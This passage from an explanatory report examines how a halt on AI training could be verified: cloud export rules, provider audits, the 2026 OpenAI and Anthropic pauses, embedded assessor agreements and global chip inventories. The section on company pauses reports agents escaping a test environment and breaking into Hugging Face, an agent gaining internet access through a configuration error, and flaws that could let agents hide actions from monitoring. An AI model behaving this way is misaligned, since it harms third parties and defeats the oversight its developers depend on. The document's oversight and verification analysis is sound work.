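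According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". For a single chip, the measure is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, and

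12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than a century to reach 10²⁷. The threshold is therefore strict enough for a halt with a high ceiling on training runs, but too loose for the lowest ceiling anyone has proposed.

The threshold applies to one data centre or to a group of "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is unclear whether this covers a customer that rents 750 H100s at each of fifty unconnected sites and coordinates them with its own software. The customer would have 37,500 H100s, but each provider might believe that it was under the limit. Ordinary pretraining would run poorly across these sites, but they could produce attempts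 for reinforcement learning. A halt on one developer should apply its limit to the customer's total, so some agency would have to add up the reports from every provider.

The rule also requires suppliers to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the centre can't or won't give enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. This gives the supplier a strong reason to insist on an answer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the check also covers a customer that trains models for a restricted company, as a contractor might do for a halted developer.

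The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. The operator of a foreign data centre needs a licence if it starts to provide a restricted company with more than the permitted amount, even if someone else imported the chips. A regulator could adapt most of this for a halt by identifying the restricted customer by name instead of by the location of its headquarters.

It could not adopt the rule unchanged, however, because most of the data centres that matter are in the United States. ChinaTalk reports that the rule doesn't currently cover them, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the point. The rule's text refers to data centres "wherever located", but a licence is required only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. Moving a chip from an American warehouse to an American data centre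 is none of these. For a halt at Anthropic, the same gap would leave out the sites in Texas and New York, and very probably most of the others.

WilmerHale also doubts that the bureau has clear authority for everything in the rule. The bureau used to advise that supplying computing power as a service fell outside export controls, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. The bureau supported a bill to change this, but the bill has not become law. A company under a halt would have good reason to raise the same objection in court. Congress could remove the doubt by giving a domestic regulator explicit power over cloud providers.

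One exemption makes the rule depend on what the chips do as well as who the customer is. No licence is needed if the restricted company uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content. ChinaTalk raises this as a concern because ByteDance, DayOne's likely main customer, runs one of the world's largest recommender systems. The supplier has to report the arrangement to the bureau, but a report doesn't prove that the chips are used for nothing else. Somebody would have to check the work itself, and would face the same difficulties as in distinguishing training from inference.

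It is too early to say whether the rule works. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops will set China's frontier computing power back by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. Much of the rule's effect therefore depends on enforcement, and the enforcement record is not encouraging.

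Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, shows how slow enforcement can be. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that, by the government's account, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have delayed restrictions to avoid a quarrel with China.

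A regulator checking a halt could not wait that long for records. A government might also hesitate, for a different political reason, to act against one of its own most valuable companies. Fixed deadlines and automatic penalties would serve the regulator better than a power to investigate when it chooses.

### One bad report out of five

Suppose a halted developer rents a million H100-equivalents from five providers: 400,000 from Provider A, 300,000 from B, 150,000 from C, 100,000 from D and 50,000 from E. That is 720 million available chip-hours in a 30-day month. Each provider has to send its records at the end of the month.

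Four of the providers send the auditors usage records, and their figures match the developer's logs. Provider D sends nothing. Its 100,000 chips account for 72 million chip-hours, so the auditors have no independent record for 10% of the total. The developer's logs may list those chips as serving customers, but nobody else has confirmed it yet.

Suppose instead that D reports on time but gets the figure wrong. It reports 100,000 chips but has leased another 20,000 to a company that the developer controls. D failed to connect that company's name with the developer. The developer also leaves these chips out of its logs, so the two sets of records agree and U is zero, even though both omit 14.4 million chip-hours a month.

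The table shows what each failure could conceal, and also includes a rental just under the American threshold. It assumes that every hidden chip trains at 40% of its peak speed.

| What the auditors miss | Chip-hours in 30 days | FLOP in 30 days | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of D's 100,000 chips | 72 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 20,000 chips leased under another name | 14.4 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 35 hours | About 4 years |
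| 760 chips, just under the American threshold | 0.55 million | 7.9 × 10²³ | 38 days | More than 100 years |

The late report is easier to deal with, though it looks worse in the table, because the auditors know it is missing and can fill the gap afterwards if the records turn out to be sound. A month's delay leaves plenty of time to intervene if the ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP. But the developer could break a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP before the end of the first working day, so the auditors would need something close to a live feed instead of monthly reports.

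Late reports would also be common. If each of the five providers is on time in 95% of months, and their delays are unrelated, all five will be on time in only 77% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one late report is about 95%. Inspectors can't treat every delay as an attempt to cheat, but they can require the provider to suspend the developer's access to the chips until the report arrives. Customers would notice the interruption, so both the provider and the developer would have a reason to be punctual.

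The wrong report is more dangerous because it raises no alarm. To find the 20,000 chips, the auditors need evidence that doesn't depend on D having recognised its customer, such as payments and power use. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, somebody is paying D about $29 million a month, and the chips draw roughly 20 megawatts. If D has to account for all the chips in its buildings, not only those it attributes to the developer, the lease will appear under some customer's name, and the auditors can ask who that customer is.

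Checking even one company's halt therefore requires some information about other companies. D's other customers could reasonably object to a regulator reading their contracts. The auditors could start with totals and ask for names only where a customer rents more than some minimum, perhaps the American threshold of 760 H100-equivalents. They would then have to investigate a limited number of large accounts, most of which would belong to well-known companies with nothing to do with the halt.

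## What did the company pauses of 2026 show about outside checking?

No regulator has yet checked a training halt in this way. The closest cases are pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves in the summer and autumn of 2026. All were partial, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. During the same months, OpenAI let a few outside researchers work in its offices to test safeguards. They were not there to check the pauses, but their experience gives some idea of what embedded assessors can find.

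### OpenAI's August pause

In July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The post described the pause in the past tense and gave no start date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the Hugging Face incident. The "August pause" therefore happened sometime between the July break-in and 18 August, and ended before the public heard about it.

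In a separate, longer stoppage, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, and the company restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Much of the other work continued. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let the jobs back one at a time as they met new security rules. Smaller training runs and some training of Astra went ahead under stricter controls. Neither post mentions a stop to pretraining.

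OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The second reason resembles a trigger, because the company's Preparedness Framework, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a level it calls Critical. OpenAI tested Astra, said on 7 August that it might have reached that level, and confirmed this on 1 September. In the same post, it judged its safeguards good enough to release the model. The White House knew about the delay only because OpenAI "voluntarily informed" it, an official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

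Outsiders could confirm that Astra was not on sale. They had no way to tell whether a cluster was training it.

### Anthropic's partial pauses

Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026). The article says neither company was stopping and mentions only OpenAI as having paused some work.

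On 31 August, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. (An environment is a set of tasks and the program that scores attempts at them.) If the pause lasted until the end of August, part of Anthropic's training had already stopped when Axios published its article, and the reporters didn't know. Lower-risk environments presumably kept running. Anthropic made the decision itself, and no outside body appears to have published a check of what stopped.

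### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's second pause was shorter and broader. The Press Trust of India article *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This went further in one respect than a training halt, which would let existing models keep using tools. The pause did not cover less capable models, and outsiders had to rely on the company's account of which models were covered.

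News reports differ on the cause of OpenAI's pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI later attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI is best placed to know its own reasons, and the two accounts are compatible if the disclosure about federal websites merely happened to come on the same day.

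OpenAI had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It tested the safeguards itself, by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, about six days after announcing the pause, and disclosed this on 23 October.

For 22 days, a rival or regulator relying on OpenAI's announcements would have believed that the pause was still in force. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can perform about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times what it takes to pretrain a model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. OpenAI was free to resume at any time, but under an agreed halt, inspectors would need to know about a restart within hours or days.

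### Two researchers inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually tested OpenAI's models remotely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol over the internet in June, under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors the company's agents, the broadcaster CNA reported in October. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Both had an escort and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

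They found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and another could have let coding agents get around security restrictions. This is an impressive result for two people in three weeks, and it supports letting outsiders in. It also means a developer's monitoring records can be incomplete even when nobody at the company is trying to hide anything, so an inspector checking a halt shouldn't rely on them alone.

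OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The company told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. An assessor checking a halt would have to return and inspect, because the developer's statement that it has switched off a run is the claim being checked.

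METR and Redwood had more access in the July pilot than METR had in earlier work, but their right to publish was in one way weaker. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they expected more openness in future. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state publicly that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those noted in the report.

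In a separate exercise, the two organisations also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Their team of three spent six days on site, two at first and the rest over two more visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered considerably less reliable than human researchers. Fortune (2026) criticised OpenAI for limiting the investigation to the attack itself and for not giving the team access to the model that was largely responsible. Anyone reading a large developer's logs during a halt would face the same volume of material and would need far more than six days.

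The researchers' stay from July to August probably overlapped with OpenAI's two-week pause. They could perhaps have confirmed the pause, but their job was to assess the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July.

### The November agreements

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar promise. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models.

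The main terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the long quotations in the newsletter thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Extent | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
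| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that existing tests may have missed | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks from early December; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Its own report with redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
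| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's teams | Findings as the work proceeds, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors negotiated some useful protections. Transluce takes no payment, will publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Goodfire's role is harder to distinguish from consulting, and thezvi compares it to contract work.

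Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the members of Transluce's team and chooses which employees Apollo Research can speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might learn of things they hadn't asked about. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September pledge an "overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

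OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord.

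Companies have reason to be cautious, since an assessor who has seen several companies' methods could carry secrets between them. That could justify locked-down devices and perhaps some vetting of staff, but it is a weaker argument for keeping assessors away from employees who want to talk to them. The critics are right about the pledge, though, because assessors who can speak freely only to approved staff and cannot use Slack do not have the access an employee would normally have.

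### Which of these rights would help to check a halt?

Even full employee-level access would have been designed for testing safeguards rather than verifying a halt. An assessor who tests safeguards can work from a sample, because one transcript of a model evading its controls is enough to show that the controls can fail. Verifying a halt requires evidence that no forbidden training is running anywhere, so METR could examine OpenAI's largest run completely and still miss a second run in another building.

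| What checking a halt needs | What OpenAI's assessors have |
|---|---|
| Source code | Access according to the needs of each assessment |
| Evidence from known training runs | METR can sample checkpoints (saved copies of a model) and records from one run |
| Interviews with engineers | Approved staff, and others on request |
| Records of every job on every cluster | Not among the resources OpenAI lists |
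| Leases, payments and cloud providers' records | Not among the resources OpenAI lists |
| Presence for as long as the halt lasts | Six weeks at Transluce's pilot, four months at Apollo Research's |
| Freedom to report a violation at once | No such right announced |

The same access to checkpoints would work well for verifying a training halt. On the first day of a halt, an assessor could record a digital fingerprint of the newest weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of them. If the fingerprint of the model in use changed later, the developer would have to explain why. This would catch further training of the copy the assessor sees, but the developer could still train another copy elsewhere.

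OpenAI's monitoring could also provide a starting list of jobs. Since August, the company has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. To enforce that rule, it has to know which jobs are covered, so an assessor could ask for the list and compare it with the chips' recorded hours. The list would omit pretraining and jobs without tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, but a check only for whether training is running would not need to read every step the model takes.

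Some of the publication terms would do harm in a halt. A model that crosses a trigger may well be unreleased, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models. It could still tell the board's safety committee, but the committee belongs to the organisation under inspection. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if they learned of it before it was fixed, but it would also give a developer time to finish or move a hidden training run.

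The rules on employees matter most, because a secret run needs engineers and one of them might talk. Under Apollo Research's terms, assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who contact them and are not on the approved list. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm it. These terms would probably discourage an engineer who knew about a forbidden run, especially after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. To verify a halt, assessors would need a confidential channel to a regulator that the company couldn't monitor or delay.

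OpenAI could test some of this without waiting for a law. It expects to have to "hit pause" again, and next time it could give METR a list of the runs it is stopping, let METR compare that list with the job records, and have METR announce the restart the day it happens. The check would cover only the clusters that OpenAI declared, but this would be the first company pause whose dates an outside group had checked.

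## How would a worldwide halt count the AI chips that already exist?

A regulator checking one company can start from that company's contracts and invoices. A worldwide halt has no such starting point, because nobody knows exactly how many AI chips exist or where they all are. Inspectors would first need a baseline inventory, a verified count of chips and sites to compare with later findings. Even if a country declares 900,000 chips and inspectors find all of them, it may own another 100,000 that it didn't declare.

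Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips once and install cameras so that none could leave unnoticed. They prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centres, partly because a training run could be split across many small sites and partly because so few companies make the chips. Future chips might report their location by responding to signals from servers in known places, since a fast response proves that the chip is near. But anyone who extracted the secret key with which a chip signs its responses could fake the location, so for now inspectors have to check in person.

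MIRI argues in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that old chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s can do as much training after the world's stock has tripled as before. MIRI also doubts that voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

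### The world's stock

Epoch AI, which publishes the most detailed public estimates, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, because owners need time to install what they buy. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit, in warehouses or in half-finished buildings, so a census of only working data centres could miss up to two-fifths of the stock.

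These figures are a year old. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to double or triple in 2026, which would bring it to 40 to 60 million by now.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | About 7 million |
| Meta | About 2.3 million |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips | About 850,000 |
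| xAI | About 550,000 |
| Chinese owners, from legal purchases and domestic production | About 1.2 million |
| Chinese owners, from smuggling | About 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Everyone else | Roughly 2 to 3 million |

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners hold 71% of the total, or about 14 million. The figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is that 14 million minus the holdings of Google and Meta, which make up about half of it. The last row is the rest of the 20 million.

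American companies own at least 78% of the existing stock of AI chips, and Chinese owners have about a tenth. These shares don't show how much of the stock is in each country, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover location and American companies often build data centres abroad. Under a treaty, each government would presumably declare the chips on its own territory, so inspectors would need to find out where each owner keeps its chips before they could check the declarations against a list of owners.

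For chip types, the clearest figures cover one quarter's deliveries. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the following for the last quarter of 2025:

| Maker | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

All these numbers are uncertain because chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI infers most quantities from revenue and typical prices. *AI Chip Sales* reports that the true value could usually be about 1.5 times higher or lower than the central estimate. Nvidia's figures are the most reliable and Amazon's the least. The estimates also do not account for chips that owners have retired, and they leave out some smaller makers.

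Even careful analysts can miscount a large number of chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded that the institute had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, inflating its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

The estimates are much better where an owner publishes a lot. CoreWeave has disclosed its number of chips for some years and its electrical capacity for others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses these figures to estimate that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents in service at the end of 2025, and checks the result in two ways. At typical rental prices, that many chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in the year, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. The ratio of chips to electricity at a large data centre in Texas implied 734,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates agree to within about 6%, which is impressive for outsiders, but a 6%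 error in a count of the world's stock would be 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

### Balancing the books

Compute accounting means reconciling the chips that factories have made with the chips that inspectors can find. The calculation is a subtraction:

G = M − R − L

The number of chips unaccounted for is G = M − R − L, where M is the number made, R the number retired or destroyed, and L the number inspectors have located. Inspectors also have to count chips in warehouses and on ships as part of L. Nvidia alone held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's total excludes it.

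Several industries hold records for each term, and every record has its own weakness.

| Record | Term | What it shows | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry logs | M | Silicon wafers processed for each chip design | Some chips on every wafer fail, and the failure rate is a trade secret |
| Packaging logs | M | Processors joined to their memory | Some units fail later tests |
| Memory shipments | M | Enough memory for how many chips | Stockpiles; designs need different amounts |
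| Sales ledgers | M, L | The first buyer, often with serial numbers | The first buyer may be a server assembler, not the final owner |
| Customs records | L | Chips that crossed a border | False descriptions and smuggling |
| Scrap and repair records | R | Chips taken out of use | Patchy records; a "scrapped" chip may still work |
| Site declarations | L | Where the chips are now | Omissions, double counting and copied serial numbers |

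The records for M are probably the best, because chips have to pass through a few very large factories. Inspectors can also check these records against one another. AI chips use stacks of a special fast memory that only a handful of companies make, with five working stacks in an H100 and eight in Nvidia's newer B200. If the memory makers shipped 8 million stacks, the factories could have made at most 1.6 million H100s or 1 million B200s. Inspectors would also need the packaging logs to tell which chip the factories made.

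Suppose the makers' records show 20 million chips, treating each as one H100. Owners report that they have scrapped 500,000, and inspectors locate 19.3 million. Then

G = 20,000,000 − 500,000 − 19,300,000 = 200,000

The missing chips are only 1% of the stock, but they could be enough for about two training runs like Astra's at once. Fithian's estimate for training Astra was more than 100,000 chips.

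It is also possible that no chips are missing. Suppose the production figure could be wrong by 1%, the scrap figure by 20% and the count of located chips by 0.2%. These come to 200,000, 100,000 and about 39,000 chips. If the errors are independent, the error in the gap is

√(200,000² + 100,000² + 39,000²) ≈ 227,000

That is more than the gap itself, so the inspectors could not tell a hidden frontier cluster from poor bookkeeping.

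Better records could make a gap of 200,000 unmistakable. If inspectors knew production and location to within 0.1% and scrap to within 5%, the combined error would fall to about 37,000. The largest remaining error would be in the scrap figure, so inspectors may need to watch owners destroy old chips, or at least collect the remains.

The largest acceptable gap depends on the ceiling for training runs. The table assumes that all the missing chips work on one run at 40% of their peak speed.

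| Gap in a stock of 20 million | Missing chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 145 days |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 14 days | 40 years |

An inventory accurate to 0.1% would probably be good enough for a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, at least for a few years. No plausible inventory is accurate enough for a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have to combine the inventory with other evidence, such as tips from informants and searches for hidden sites.

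With a list of serial numbers instead of just a total, inspectors could identify which 200,000 chips are missing. The sales ledger records the first buyer of each chip, so inspectors could begin by asking those buyers.

### The limit of 16 chips

MIRI's draft agreement has the strictest inventory rules. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside those facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would help find the chips by combining supply-chain records with compulsory reports, electricity data and tips from whistleblowers.

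The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need no permission.

The limit on chips fits the limits on training fairly well, because an unmonitored group of 16 H100s could not break the ban quickly. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about half that with less precise 8-bit numbers, for which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists a peak speed about twice as high. They could pass 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, though, so inspectors would still depend on owners to report such runs.

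One objection is that a threshold of 16 is far too low. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two ordinary AI servers. A university department with three servers would have to hand them over to a monitored site. Thousands of hospitals, start-ups and laboratories that have no intention of building a frontier model would have to do the same, and each would add to the inspectors' work.

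MIRI defends low limits mainly on the grounds that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. Some models close to the frontier in 2025 took only a little more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI gives about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. MIRI says negotiators could adjust the limits at the start or later.

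This is a good argument for a 16-chip threshold if the ceiling on training stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, because 1,000 unmonitored H100s could reach that in a month. It is much weaker if the ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 16 chips about 5,000 years to reach and 5,000 chips almost 16 years. With the higher ceiling, governments could exempt most universities and small firms, and inspectors could spend their time on large owners.

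The lower limit may not last, either. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 16 chips today would take about five in a year, two in two years and one in three years. Inspectors can't monitor every powerful computer, which is one reason MIRI would also restrict research on better algorithms.

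### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are the largest known gap in the records. A black market supplies China with chips that American export controls bar. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the size of this market in two ways.

For the first estimate, the institute added up the chips in criminal charges and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, guessing that about a quarter of smuggled chips are detected, though the share could be from 10% to 80%. This gave a central estimate of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China, where reporters have counted dozens, by what each might sell in a year. Adding an allowance for buyers who avoid dealers gave about 700,000.

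The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, although both rely on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find. The range is 1.3 million wide, more than six times the 200,000 missing chips in the example above.

A few large operations may account for much of the chip smuggling. Fortune (2026) reports that American prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI estimates that the alleged shipments amount to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. According to Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), American officials suspect that the Southeast Asian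 company was a key firm in Thailand's national AI programme.

Other routes are smaller and harder to notice. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found that some restricted chips reach China through university purchases. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged an executive over 917 servers that two companies bought in 41 transactions, an average of 22 at a time (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

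### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American authorities have been investigating since 2024, is a useful test of compute accounting because it is only one owner. Between 2023 and November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. If Megaspeed retired none, the gap is

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

or 37% of the imports. Most of the missing chips seem to be from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, so Epoch AI values them at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China, since some could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't catalogue.

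After two years, investigators have not established where Megaspeed's chips are. American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company in person and questioned its chief executive, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, but large shipments to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, continued for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

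Customs records haven't resolved the matter either. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia* reports that Speedmatrix could import AI chips into Malaysia without a permit. Since July 2025 it has needed a permit to re-export American AI chips, and the trade ministry has never issued it one. This is consistent with the chips having stayed in Malaysia or having left illegally. Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that any left. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed hired an American law firm in November 2026 to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Megaspeed has not said how many it owns.

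Some of the best evidence of where chips have ended up has come from records kept for purposes other than export control. TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026) describes company filings that mention restricted servers at a site linked to Megaspeed's founder. One company had pledged a rack of them as collateral for a 96-million-yuan loan. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte then traced serial numbers from the Shanghai site to servers it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. Gigabyte said it didn't know how they had reached Shanghai, but the same serial numbers would at least let an inspector identify the customer to question.

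Serial numbers on labels are easy to fake. In his 2025 *Written Testimony* to a committee of Congress, the technology analyst Gregory Allen cited an investigation into smugglers who had sent servers to China and then learned that an inspection was coming. They copied the servers' serial numbers and stuck the copies on other machines. Inspectors should therefore read the identity stored in the chip itself and compare the full list across sites to find duplicates.

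For a worldwide halt, whether China declares its smuggled chips matters more than how they got there. Epoch AI notes that selling such chips is not illegal inside China, so Beijing could list them without prosecuting its own companies. But the list would expose the smugglers' suppliers abroad, and some owners would expect the United States to demand the chips back. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would probably lead owners to declare more of them than a threat of punishment would. American politicians might find an amnesty hard to accept, because it would let Chinese companies keep chips they had bought in breach of American law.

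### Chinese factories and small owners

An amnesty would not help with chips that China makes itself. The US government can demand Nvidia's sales records, which are in the United States, and a Taiwanese company makes most of Nvidia's chips. Huawei designs its chips in China and relies increasingly on Chinese factories, so foreign inspectors would need access to those factories' records.

Huawei makes a small share of the world's AI chips, but enough that errors in its records would matter. At its late-2025 rate, it ships about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year. Understating production by 20% would hide about 106,000 of these a year, roughly the number of chips that Fithian thinks Astra required. American inspectors would want to see the foundry and packaging logs, and China could reasonably ask for the same access to Nvidia's suppliers. Both sides would have to reveal commercial secrets, including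 how many of their chips fail.

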